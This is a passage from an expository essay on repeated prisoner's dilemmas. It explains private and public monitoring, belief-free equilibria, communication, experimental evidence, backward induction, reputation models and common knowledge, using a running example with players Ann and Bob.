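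Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asked whether players might arrive at matching beliefs on their own if each knew only that the others were rational and that their beliefs would prove correct. He found that these two assumptions can contradict each other. For example, a couple may want to meet but prefer different places. She reasons that he will correctly foresee her choice and follow it, so she should go to her favourite place. He reasons the same way about his, and they can't both be right. In the running example, this reasoning leads Ann and Bob to grim trigger, because each would like to be foreseen cooperating. But the argument depends on an unusual definition of rationality, in which Ann assumes Bob's belief will change to match whatever she picks. On the ordinary definition, she chooses her best reply to a fixed conjecture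 about him, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

Dekel and Siniscalchi read the theorems for three or more players as negative results because the assumptions are so demanding. They conclude that "equilibrium behavior cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone". They think learning from past play may justify Nash equilibrium more convincingly than anything the players could deduce about each other beforehand.

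## Can partners cooperate when they see different records of past play?

Learning from past play is simplest when everyone has seen the same moves. So far Ann and Bob have always seen each other's moves, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. This makes the history of their supergame common knowledge, so if both use grim trigger, they always agree on whether punishment is due.

Many partners know less than this. In 1964 the economist George Stigler considered firms that agree to keep prices high but can secretly undercut each other. A firm whose sales fall can't tell whether a rival has cheated or customers are buying less, and its rivals don't see its sales figures. This is private monitoring, in which each player gets a noisy signal that nobody else sees. Under public monitoring the signals may be just as noisy, but everyone sees the same ones, as firms do when they all watch a market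 price.

### Why grim trigger fails

Suppose Ann and Bob play the running example at δ = 3/4, and the signal of each player's move is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other signal. The payoffs in the table are now averages. Ann's earnings in each round depend only on her own move and her signal of Bob's, so she learns nothing more about his move from them.

Grim trigger still works under public monitoring. Both players cooperate until either signal shows a defection, then defect forever. False alarms end cooperation in almost 10 per cent of rounds, but Ann still expects 3.09 in total from cooperating and only 2.07 from defecting from the start. She is also willing to punish. If the signal of Bob's first move shows a defection, she is certain it is an error, because she knows he starts by cooperating. But Bob has seen the same signal and will now defect, so her best reply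 is to defect too.

If the signals are private instead, Ann sees only the signal of Bob's move, and Bob sees only the signal of hers. Each plans to defect forever after seeing a bad signal. In this example, Ann sees one after the first round.

1. She is sure that Bob cooperated, so she reads the signal as noise.
2. Bob doesn't know what she saw. She cooperated, so there is a 95 per cent chance that his own signal was good and that he will cooperate again.
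3. If she punishes him by defecting from now on, she expects 1.97 from the rest of the supergame. If she carries on as though the signal had been good, she expects 3.00.

Ann therefore ignores the signal, and Bob would do the same in her place. But if Bob ignores a bad signal after the first round, Ann can defect in the first round and gain 1 without being punished. If he ignored every bad signal, she could earn 2 in each round by always defecting. Neither player wants to start the punishment, although it would be severe enough to deter defection if they carried it out. Against a partner who really did use grim trigger, Ann would expect 3.21 from using it too and 2.08 from always defecting.

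Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) explain in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* that the same reasoning rules out any equilibrium in which players are certain to cooperate until they see a bad signal and then certain to punish. When errors are independent, any equilibrium that supports cooperation must include some randomising.

A bad signal is better evidence of defection after the first round. In the first round, Ann has no doubt that Bob is cooperating, so a bad signal gives her no information about what he did. Now suppose her first signal is good and her second is bad. The second signal may be wrong, or Bob may have received a false bad signal about her in the first round and started defecting. Each explanation requires exactly one error, so she thinks them equally likely.

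### Starting with some doubt

In 1997 Tadashi Sekiguchi found an equilibrium in which each player is unsure which strategy the other is playing. Mailath and Morris (2005) describe it in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*. Before the repeated game starts, each player secretly chooses at random between grim trigger and always defecting, so a bad first signal may mean that Bob always defects.

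The probability of choosing grim trigger has to leave the other player indifferent between the two strategies. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, give a general formula for it. When g and l are both 1, as in the running example, and ε is the error rate, the formula reduces to

p = (1 − δ(1 − ε)²) / (δ(1 − 2ε)).

At δ = 3/4 and ε = 0.05, the belief threshold is 0.48, compared with 1/3 under perfect monitoring. If Ann's first signal is bad, her belief that Bob chose grim trigger drops from 48 per cent to under 5 per cent, so defecting is better for her. If the signal is good, her belief rises to about 95 per cent.

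The construction only just works at these values. After a long run of good signals followed by a bad one, Ann still thinks there is a 46 per cent chance that Bob will cooperate next time. She needs 48 per cent to go on cooperating, so she punishes. At δ = 9/10 she would need only 23 per cent, so she would keep cooperating despite the bad signal. Sekiguchi dealt with patient players by splitting the supergame into several interleaved games. With three games, the first is played in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, and the second in rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on. Consecutive rounds of the same game are then three rounds apart, which makes the players less patient within each game, and a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.73.

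With this remedy, each player in the running example defects from the start more than half the time and expects a payoff of only about 1 from the whole supergame, compared with 4 from full cooperation under perfect monitoring. Sekiguchi's equilibrium gives much higher payoffs when signals are almost perfect, and in 2002 V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara used the same approach to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with such signals.

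Ann doesn't need to know what Bob has seen, but she must start with the right conjecture about how he starts and keep updating it. It is also hard to see why Bob would randomise with exactly this probability, since he is indifferent. For players who meet strangers, Aoyagi and colleagues offer a more natural interpretation in which nobody randomises, but 48 per cent of the population uses grim trigger and the rest always defect. This interpretation still requires some process that brings the population to that figure.

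### Making the partner indifferent

In a belief-free equilibrium, by contrast, Ann doesn't need a belief about what Bob has seen. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, and separately Michele Piccione, published equilibria of this kind in 2002. Each player randomises to keep the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so Ann's beliefs about Bob's private record don't affect which actions are best for her.

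The simplest version remembers only the last signal. Bob cooperates with probability p after a good signal and q after a bad one. If Ann cooperates in some round, it costs her 1, whatever Bob is doing. It also raises the chance that Bob sees a good signal from 5 to 95 per cent, which makes him more likely to cooperate in the next round by 0.9 × (p − q). His cooperation is worth 2 to her, and there is a 3/4 chance that the next round happens. She is indifferent when

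1 = 3/4 × 0.9 × 2 × (p − q), or p − q = 0.74.

Bob can therefore always cooperate after a good signal and cooperate with probability 0.26 after a bad one. If both players do this and cooperate in the first round, each expects a total of 3.78, close to 4.

These equilibria require players to know the game very precisely, instead of knowing their partner's record. If signals were wrong 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, the gap between p and q would have to be 0.83, and Ann would strictly prefer to defect if Bob kept the gap at 0.74. Bob also has to cooperate after 26 per cent of bad signals, even though any other percentage would suit him equally well.

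Ely, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski showed in 2005 that belief-free strategies can't deliver a folk theorem for every game. In 2006, Hörner and Olszewski proved a general folk theorem for almost perfect private monitoring by dividing play into long blocks of rounds and requiring players to be indifferent only at the start of each block. In 2022, Takuo Sugaya extended the folk theorem to signals that need not be accurate, as long as there are enough different ones. The 2006 and 2022 results hold without the players talking or sharing a random signal.

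All of these authors assume that the players know how the game and its signals work. Sugaya and Yuichi Yamamoto dropped part of this assumption in 2020. In their model, an initially unknown state of the world may determine the payoffs or the accuracy of the signals, and the players learn the state from private observations. They prove a folk theorem in which the players also achieve common learning, meaning that each eventually becomes almost certain of the state, almost certain that the others are almost certain, and so on. The state becomes nearly common knowledge, though the players may still have different records of each other's moves.

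The usual objection is that real people could never use such strategies. Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite, whom Dvorak and Fehrler quote, called them "unrealistically complex and fragile". Bhaskar and Eric van Damme objected that some of these equilibria require a player to randomise differently after two histories that leave her with the same payoffs to choose between, and that small private fluctuations in payoffs often destroy such equilibria. Yuval Heller showed in 2017 that without communication, none of the known constructions can sustain anything except defection if the equilibrium must also pass a fairly weak test of evolutionary stability.

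### When the records almost match

Independent errors are an extreme case. Two business partners who read the same monthly accounts will occasionally misread them, but when one sees a loss, the other almost certainly does too. Mailath and Morris call this almost-public monitoring and ask which equilibria of a game with public signals survive when the signals become slightly private.

Strategies with bounded recall, in which a player's next move depends only on the last L signals for some fixed L, remain equilibria when the partners' records differ slightly. Mailath and Morris proved this in a 2002 paper and again, for more general signals, in the published version of *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (2006). If the partners' readings agree 99 per cent of the time, their last three readings all agree about 97 per cent of the time, so each can be confident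 that the other is about to do what the plan requires. Over a hundred rounds, however, the chance that all the readings agree is only 37 per cent, so if a strategy depends on the whole history, old disagreements can still affect play.

Under grim trigger, a partner who sees bad accounts stops working for good. Suppose the accounts are bad in the first month, and Ann stops, expecting Bob to do the same. Then the accounts are good for many months in a row. If good accounts are more likely when one partner works than when neither does, each good month is evidence that Bob misread the first month's accounts and is still working. Eventually Ann becomes so confident of this that she would rather cooperate than go on punishing him. Mailath and Morris show that grim trigger remains an equilibrium in the opposite case, where good accounts are more likely when neither partner works (which would be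 rather odd for a business), because a run of good months then confirms that Bob has stopped.

Even in this case, the equilibrium can fail if Ann's readings contain more detail than the public signal did. For example, there might be two kinds of good month, one of which is more common when Bob is working. A long enough run of that kind will again persuade Ann that he is working. The main theorem of Mailath and Morris generalises this example. It covers equilibria in which each player would lose by deviating, early signals can affect behaviour indefinitely, and the strategies need only finitely many internal states. If the private signals are rich enough, none of these remains an equilibrium, however close the monitoring is to public.

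The two results do not cover every strategy. A few strategies have neither bounded recall nor the kind of lasting memory that the theorem excludes, and the theorem does not cover randomised strategies, which may be more robust. It is also not known how much cooperation players lose by forgetting. Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota found versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which bounded recall drastically shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs, at least when both players must always behave alike. Still, the standard textbook strategy is the fragile one. Partners need to be confident that they agree about the recent past, and a longer memory can undermine that confidence.

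### Telling each other what happened

Partners who can talk have a more direct solution. In 1998 Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, studied games in which players publicly report their private signals. The reports give players a common record on which to base punishments, much as the cook's announcement gave the diners a shared fact to reason from.

The players also need a reason to report their signals honestly. If Ann gained when Bob was punished, she would report bad signals she never saw, and if punishing him hurt her, she would keep quiet about real ones. Dvorak and Fehrler explain that the punishment has to leave her equally well off, so that she is willing to tell the truth. When the players' signals are correlated, each report can be checked against the other, and this can make honesty strictly better than lying. Heller found that equilibria with truthful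 reports can pass his stability tests because they give players a strict incentive to cooperate.

Real cartels seem to have discovered this too. Dvorak and Fehrler cite a history of the American sugar-refining cartel, whose members met weekly, partly to find out whether anyone had cheated. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins worked hard to make each member's sales known to the others. Cartel members may also have talked for other reasons, such as building trust.

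### What people do with private signals

Aoyagi and colleagues tested how much monitoring matters when people can't talk. They recruited 206 subjects at New York University to play between 9 and 22 supergames with δ = 0.9, changing partners each time. Some saw their partner's moves exactly. Others saw public or private signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Average payoffs were the same in all three conditions, and the experimenters added random variation to the payoffs under perfect monitoring, so that only the information differed. After each supergame, subjects saw the full record of moves and signals.

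The results below are from the 2015 version of the study, and the cooperation rates are from the last four supergames. The response gap is how much more often subjects cooperated after a good signal than after a bad one.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in the first round** | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| **Cooperation in all rounds** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| **Response gap in the belief-free equilibrium** | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
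| **Response gap observed** | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

People still cooperated when their signals were private. The overall cooperation rate was the same under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring, and its difference from the rate under public monitoring was not statistically significant. Under private monitoring, partners made the same move 66 per cent of the time. After the first round, their moves matched about 12 percentage points more often than if they had chosen independently.

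However, the subjects don't seem to have cooperated by using the strategies that theorists devised. In the belief-free equilibrium, players must respond more strongly to noisy signals than to accurate ones, because noise weakens the link between what a player does and what her partner sees. The subjects responded more strongly to accurate signals, and Aoyagi and colleagues report that Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama had found the same pattern when they varied the noise in private signals. The subjects' choices don't fit Sekiguchi's mixture of grim trigger and constant defection either. Aoyagi and colleagues estimated that, under private monitoring, 27 per cent of subjects always defected but only about 1 per cent used ordinary grim trigger.

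About 20 per cent kept a running score between −2 and 2, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperated unless the score was negative. Another 10 per cent or so used a version of grim trigger that is set off only by three bad signals in a row. Most of the cooperative strategies were lenient, meaning a player could keep cooperating after a single bad signal. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) likewise conclude that strategies are more lenient and more complex under imperfect monitoring than under perfect monitoring.

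This supports the objection that the equilibria are too delicate for people to use, but not the conclusion that people therefore can't cooperate. Like Ann, many subjects gave their partner the benefit of the doubt after one bad signal, but unlike the Bob who ignores everything, they punished after several. The similar cooperation rates don't show whether their rules were best replies to each other.

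The experiment also made cooperation attractive. Dvorak and Fehrler calculate that grim trigger was worth using under private monitoring if a subject believed that at least 13 per cent of partners used it. In their own experiment, with 458 participants in Konstanz, δ = 0.8 and an error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold was 77 per cent. Without communication, only 43 per cent cooperated in the first round of the last three supergames under private monitoring, compared with 38 per cent under perfect monitoring and 28 per cent under public monitoring. Dvorak and Fehrler found no effect of monitoring on average cooperation. Uncertainty about the partner's strategy seems to have affected cooperation much more than uncertainty about the partner's past moves.

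Other experiments suggest that this isn't always so. Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Private Monitoring Revisited*, compared several sets of payoffs and found that public signals produced more cooperation than private ones only when cooperation was costly and brought little benefit. This is hard to reconcile with Dvorak and Fehrler's results, because cooperation was also costly in their experiment. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that subjects cooperated less when they had to infer each other's moves from noisy payoffs. People also cooperate less when they change partners every round within a group and can't see what happens in other pairs. A single defection can then spread through the group as people punish partners who had nothing to do with it. In theory the fear of this can sustain cooperation, but in the experiments that Aoyagi and colleagues review,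 it did so only in very small groups.

In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, when partners could chat for two minutes before a supergame, at least 92 per cent cooperated in the first round of the last three supergames under every type of monitoring. But averaged across all supergames, cooperation fell over eleven rounds by 35 percentage points under private monitoring, 31 under public monitoring and 10 under perfect monitoring. When partners could chat before every round, it fell by 8 points under public monitoring and by less than 1 point under private monitoring. This contrast was less clear statistically in the last three supergames, but in the published version Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) still conclude that repeated communication is important when monitoring is imperfect. Many participants used the chat to report their private signals truthfully, as the theory suggests they should. But repeated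 communication also made people more lenient and forgiving, so the shared record may not fully explain its effect.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, isolated the effect of better shared evidence on cooperation. All signals were public and wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one condition, the two signals always matched if the players had made the same move, so a mismatch proved that exactly one of them had defected. In the other, the errors were independent. With δ at 0.8, full cooperation was an equilibrium only in the first condition, yet average cooperation was 78 per cent in the first and 79 per cent in the second.

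More than half the subjects in the first condition understood the clue and used it. An estimated 40 per cent cooperated until the first mismatch and then defected for good. In the second condition, where no signal could prove anything, an estimated 76 per cent cooperated throughout. Subjects who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal about their partner but a good one about themselves cooperated again 79 per cent of the time in the second condition and 33 per cent in the first. All the subjects had chatted before playing, which may have made them unusually trusting, and δ was just below 0.81, the threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium with independent errors. Even so, proof of defection that both players could see led to more punishment but not more cooperation.

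## Why does a known last round undermine cooperation?

Until now, Ann and Bob have always had at least a chance of another round. If they know from the start exactly how many rounds they will play, the argument for cooperating seems to fail. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this way of solving a game, from its last move to its first, backward induction.

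The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an early example that David Hume gave in 1740. Two farmers' corn ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects that her neighbour will have no reason to help her once his own harvest is safe. So she doesn't help him, he doesn't help her, and both lose part of their crop.

### What Ann has to know

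Suppose Ann and Bob play exactly three rounds of the running example, without discounting. As Ann reasons back from the last round, she has to know more about Bob at each step.

| Round | Why Ann defects | What she must know |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | She gains 1 by defecting, whatever Bob does | The payoffs, and that this is the last round |
| **2** | Bob will defect in round 3, whatever she does now | Bob is rational and knows the game |
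| **1** | Bob will defect in rounds 2 and 3, whatever she does now | Bob also knows that she is rational and that she knows the game |

Bob defects in round 2 because he expects Ann to defect in round 3, so the last row is necessary. If he thought she might reward him for cooperating, he might cooperate, and then she might have a reason to cooperate in round 1.

For both players to reason like this over three rounds, they need second-order mutual knowledge of rationality. Each extra round adds an order, so ten rounds require ninth-order knowledge. Their mutual knowledge of the game has to go one order deeper. Cristina Bicchieri proved a general result of this kind in 1993 for games in which players take turns and see every move. Backward induction works if each player, at each of her moves, is rational, knows the game and knows what the next player to move will know. In a finite game, this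 can require a great deal of knowledge, but never common knowledge.

Ann and Bob can also reach the same result without such deep knowledge of each other's rationality. In any Nash equilibrium of the game with a known end, both defect in every round. If there were a last round in which somebody might cooperate, that player could gain 1 by defecting instead and would lose nothing afterwards, since both were going to defect anyway. So there is no such round. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for two players therefore applies, and it requires only first-order mutual knowledge, however many rounds the game has.

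### What should Bob think if Ann cooperates?

Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality, which includes every finite order of knowledge, implies the backward-induction outcome in games where players take turns and see every move. The mathematics is not in doubt, and Capretta proved the theorem again in the proof-checking language Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*. But Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and Bicchieri had been arguing since the late 1980s that players can know too much for backward induction to work.

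Their objection concerns what Bob should believe if Ann cooperates in the first round. Suppose each of them has exactly the knowledge that three rounds require. Bob knows that Ann is rational, but he doesn't know whether she knows that he knows it. He can therefore explain her cooperation by supposing that she doesn't, and defect in the remaining rounds as planned. If he does know that she knows, he can't explain her cooperation this way. It contradicts what he thought he knew, so he has to give up some of that, perhaps her rationality.

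Which belief he gives up affects what he should do next. If he decides that Ann is probably a tit-for-tat player, he should cooperate in round 2. He would lose 1 in that round, but a tit-for-tat player would respond by cooperating in round 3, which is worth 2 to him if he defects. A rational Ann who foresaw this would want to surprise him by cooperating in round 1. She would lose 1 in that round, when he defected, and gain 2 in round 2, when she defected and he cooperated.

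Bicchieri concluded that we can't predict that players will use backward induction if they have too few or too many levels of knowledge for the length of the game. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to see why players' knowledge should happen to match the number of moves. Binmore held that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after a player had departed from them.

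Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, avoided the question in one much-discussed case. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Both do better if the game goes on for a long time, but each would rather stop than let the other stop at the next move. Aumann assumed only that, at the start, the players have common knowledge that they will choose rationally at every move they actually reach. Consider the last move that play could reach under this assumption. If it came after the first move, the player moving just before it would know that the other was about to stop, and would have stopped first. So the first player must stop at once. The same kind of argument works for Ann and Bob, much as it did for Nash equilibrium, and it requires no assumption about what Bob would do after a surprise.

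This argument shows that Ann and Bob will defect throughout if they have common knowledge of rationality, but not that they can have it. If Ann expects Bob to react to a surprise by cooperating, it isn't rational for her to defect throughout. But if she cooperates, they don't have common knowledge of rationality, because the argument showed that it rules out cooperation. So they can't have it while she holds that expectation. Whether they can have it therefore depends on how they would respond to a move they were certain would not happen, which is the question the critics had raised.

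Bob could disregard the surprise, treating Ann's cooperation as a lapse and expecting her to defect from then on. Balkenborg and Winter show in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that, in Aumann's framework, backward induction requires players to know that everyone will be rational at later moves, but not that everyone was rational at earlier ones. Bob's expectation is therefore consistent, but it isn't obviously more reasonable than expecting someone who has cooperated once to do so again.

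Part of the disagreement is about what "know" means. Aumann warns that his result requires absolute certainty, and that belief with probability 1 is not enough. A player with a probability-1 belief can still be surprised and have to revise it. Asheim (1999) notes that a widely cited analysis by Elchanan Ben-Porath reached the opposite conclusion to Aumann's. Binmore himself later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if knowledge is suitably reinterpreted. On any of these readings, the argument for defecting assumes a confidence in other people's rationality that few real partners would have.

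### A small chance of tit-for-tat

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the other player can restore cooperation. In its main model, Ann assigns a small probability q to Bob being able to play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise he is rational, and he knows that she has this doubt.

With two rounds, Ann defects in the second, and so does a rational Bob. He also defects in the first, because cooperating would not change what she does in the second. Her totals are:

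| | Bob plays tit-for-tat | Bob is rational |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates, then defects** | 3 | −1 |
| **Ann defects twice** | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating in the first round is at least as good as defecting when 3q − (1 − q) ≥ 2q, or q ≥ 1/2. This requires a lot of doubt, so the model would not explain much if two rounds were typical.

In longer games, Ann has more to gain from a tit-for-tat partner, and a rational Bob has a reason to imitate one. Suppose there are four rounds and q, the probability that Bob plays tit-for-tat, is 1/4. In equilibrium, a rational Bob cooperates in the first round with probability 1/3. The overall probability that Bob cooperates in that round is therefore 1/2, and if he does, Ann's belief that he plays tit-for-tat rises to 1/2.

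- If Ann cooperates in the first round, half the time she gets 1 and expects another 2 from the remaining rounds. The other half, she gets −1 and then nothing. Her average is 1.
- If she defects, half the time she gets 2, but she can expect nothing more, because winning back a tit-for-tat partner would cost as much as she expected to gain from him. The other half, she gets nothing at all. Her average is again 1.

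So the threshold with four rounds is 1/4. It stays at 1/4 with five rounds, falls to 1/8 with six, and halves again with every two rounds after that. With ten rounds, Ann should start by cooperating if she thinks there is at least a 1-in-32 chance that Bob plays tit-for-tat.

Kreps and colleagues proved that, for any given q, the number of rounds in which either player defects is bounded, however long the game lasts. The crucial step is to compare what Bob gets by revealing that he is rational with what he gets by continuing to pretend. If he reveals it, he gets at most 2 immediately and nothing afterwards, because his rationality is then common knowledge and, by backward induction, both players defect in every remaining round. If he keeps copying Ann's last move, his total stays within 3 of hers, and she can secure an average of about q per remaining round by cooperating until he first defects.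 When enough rounds remain, pretending therefore earns him more than 2.

In the running example, this argument guarantees that Bob will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 2 + 8/q rounds remain. At q = 10 per cent, that is 82 rounds. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are not tight, and here they are very loose. Solving the example directly shows that both players are certain to cooperate until only eight rounds are left, whether the game has 20 rounds or 2,000.

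Ann may not need to doubt Bob's rationality herself. In one variation, Bob is almost certainly rational and Ann almost certainly knows it, but Bob can't tell whether she does. He cooperates in the hope that she is deceived, and she pretends to be deceived because this is better for her too. In another, Bob knows that she knows, but she isn't sure that he does. Kreps and colleagues point out that one could add levels forever. As long as Bob's rationality is not common knowledge, the players can rationally cooperate until near the end of a long game. This is consistent with backward induction requiring only finite orders of knowledge, because any fixed order is enough only for games up to a certain length.

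The kind of doubt also matters. Kreps and colleagues considered players who suspect that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. Cooperation then requires doubt on both sides, and even then, defecting throughout is an equilibrium, as is cooperating until the last few rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that the right choice of irrational player can support any of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows. So the reputation model explains cooperation only if people actually suspect each other of playing tit-for-tat.

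### When does the game end?

Ann and Bob may be sure of each other's rationality but less sure about the number of rounds, T. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known*, proved that an extremely small departure from common knowledge of T makes cooperation possible again. In the model, the players always know T to within some fixed number of rounds. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT. If T is about 1,000 and ε is 1 per cent, there is a 99 per cent chance that they have mutual knowledge of the exact length to the tenth order. Backward induction over the whole game would need about 1,000 orders. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players are never wrong by more than one round. The result extends to other games, where it allows approximately any outcome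 that gives each player at least their floor.

Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, uses a simpler model to show why such uncertainty helps. Ann and Bob each know privately when they will leave, and the game ends when the first of them goes. Suppose Ann knows that the next round will be her last. If their departures are independent, Bob probably expects to stay longer, so he will cooperate next time if she cooperates now. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 now and lets her gain 2 by defecting on him in the next round. This is worthwhile if the chance that he will still be there and not about to leave himself is at least 1/2. With the payoffs of the running example, cooperation is an equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least 1/2, the same condition as for grim trigger in an endless game.

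With these payoffs, this simple strategy can't be an equilibrium once the probability that the partners share a departure date reaches 1/3. But Salmi shows that for almost any probability below 1, there is another equilibrium, in which the partners randomise near the end and still cooperate for most of a long game. If someone announced both dates publicly, the partners would defect from the start, whereas the cook's announcement helped the diners solve their problem. Salmi suggests that an organisation planning changes may do better to tell its employees in private.

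*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), by Lisa Bruttel, Werner Güth and Ulrich Kamecke, describes a laboratory experiment in which one partner learned the true number of rounds and the other received a number that was five too low. Both knew that the game would end, and each knew that the other knew this, but the last round was not common knowledge. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, report that cooperation broke down closer to the end than in a comparison group with a commonly known last round. But many players kept cooperating even after they learned privately how many rounds were left, which suggests that uncertainty about the end was not their only reason for cooperating.

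### Does reputation explain what people do?

James Andreoni and John Miller tested the reputation model directly by changing how likely subjects were to meet a tit-for-tat player. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), every subject made 200 choices, in one of four conditions:

- **Partners** played 20 supergames of ten rounds, with a new partner for each supergame.
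- **Strangers** played 200 one-shot games.
- **Computer50** was like Partners, but with a 50 per cent chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat.
- **Computer0** was the same, but with a chance of only 0.1 per cent.

According to the summary in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), subjects cooperated most in Computer50 and least as Strangers. Partners and Computer0 were in between and did not differ statistically significantly from each other. By the end of the session, more than 60 per cent of subjects in the three repeated conditions cooperated in the first round. Cooperation stayed above 50 per cent for at least six rounds and fell below 10 per cent in the last. Among Strangers, cooperation was below 30 per cent in the last ten games. As subjects in Partners and Computer50 gained experience, their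 first defection moved on average from before round 2 to after round 5, though other experiments have found defection gradually moving earlier.

The pattern within a supergame resembles the model's prediction, and the effect of Computer50 shows that beliefs about the partner matter. The high level of cooperation among Computer0 subjects is harder to explain. Even in a ten-round version of the running example, a 0.1 per cent chance of tit-for-tat would be far too small to start cooperation. Andreoni and Miller concluded that subjects brought their own expectations about people, and that these were justified because some Strangers kept cooperating through all 200 games with no reputation to build. Similarly, Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had found that subjects in a related game behaved as if they held a "homemade" probability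 of about 17 per cent that the other player would cooperate against that player's own interest.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) found more cooperation in ten-round games than in one-shot games, but cooperation fell much more slowly over the rounds than the model predicted. They estimated that 12 or 13 per cent of their subjects were altruists, and concluded that neither altruism nor reputation alone could explain the results. According to Cox and colleagues, only a quarter of the subjects in that experiment behaved in a way consistent with reputation building.

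Cox and colleagues tried to make reputation building impossible in a repeated game where one player moves first in each round and the other responds. Subjects played five supergames, then five more in which the first mover could see how the second mover had behaved in the earlier five. Second movers had not known that their behavior would be revealed. A selfish player whose record showed that he was selfish could no longer pass for a tit-for-tat player, so the reputation model predicts less cooperation. Instead, cooperation increased. First movers trusted partners with cooperative records more, but did not trust those with bad records any less. This is strong evidence against the idea that people cooperate mainly because they are uncertain whether their partner is selfish.

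### Has common knowledge only moved?

Models with reputation or an uncertain last round relax one common-knowledge assumption but keep another. In the version of the reputation model that Cox and colleagues use, the first mover's initial probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat is common knowledge. They suggest replacing this single probability with a range of possible ones, but the players must then agree on how likely each one is. In Salmi's model, the partners must likewise agree on how their departure dates are related.

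In the four-round example, Bob pretends with probability 1/3 because he knows that Ann's doubt is 1/4. If her doubt were 1/10, he would have to choose 1/9. Ann also has to know how often he pretends, or she would draw the wrong conclusion when he cooperates. It is not clear where two strangers could get such numbers. Camerer and Weigelt estimated their 17 per cent from the subjects' behaviour, and the subjects themselves had no such estimate.

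This objection does not undermine the models as a criticism of backward induction. Changing an extreme assumption slightly and getting a different result is enough to show that defecting throughout depends on that assumption, even if the new model is unrealistic in other ways. The objection is much more damaging if the models are supposed to explain why people cooperate, because then their own assumptions about what the players know must also be plausible.

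Cox and colleagues propose an explanation that needs no shared probability. Each player guesses how long the partner will keep playing tit-for-tat, and cooperates until the risk seems too great. The guess can be wrong, and the player doesn't consider what the partner is guessing about her. In the running example, Ann should keep cooperating as long as she thinks Bob is more likely than not to cooperate in the next round. If she thinks he is equally likely to start defecting in any of the remaining rounds, this holds until four are left. The chance is then even, so she gains nothing by waiting and may as well defect. If Bob does the same, they will cooperate for the first six rounds of a ten-round game. But if Ann realised that he was reasoning this way, she would defect one round earlier, and if he expected that, he would defect a round before her.

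## Can people have common knowledge at all?

Most of the models so far treat something as common knowledge, even if it is only the probability that Bob plays tit-for-tat. Some philosophers and computer scientists think real people can't gain common knowledge of anything new, or perhaps can't have it at all.

### Infinitely many beliefs

A standard objection is that common knowledge has infinitely many levels and human minds are finite. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark wrote in 1996 that common knowledge can't describe anyone's state of mind, because it would take "an infinitely large mental capacity".

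Harvey Lederman finds this objection weak, although he makes his own case against common knowledge in the 2018 article *Uncommon Knowledge*. He points out that he knows there isn't exactly one unicorn, that there aren't exactly two, and so on for every larger number. This is an infinite amount of knowledge, but it takes no effort because it all follows from there being no unicorns.

To answer the objection in the same way, we need something finite from which all the levels of common knowledge follow. David Lewis found it in *Convention*. Suppose the cook announces in front of Ann and Bob that somebody is messy. The announcement is what Lewis called a basis for common knowledge if it meets four conditions:

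1. If the cook makes the announcement, Ann and Bob each have reason to believe that he made it.
2. Anyone with reason to believe that he made it has reason to believe that the other person does too.
3. Anyone with reason to believe that he made it has reason to believe that somebody is messy.
4. Ann and Bob have reason to expect each other to draw the same conclusions from the announcement.

The first and third conditions give Ann reason to believe that somebody is messy. The second and fourth give her reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe it too. Bob can also apply the second condition, so Ann has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that she has reason to believe it, and so on without end.

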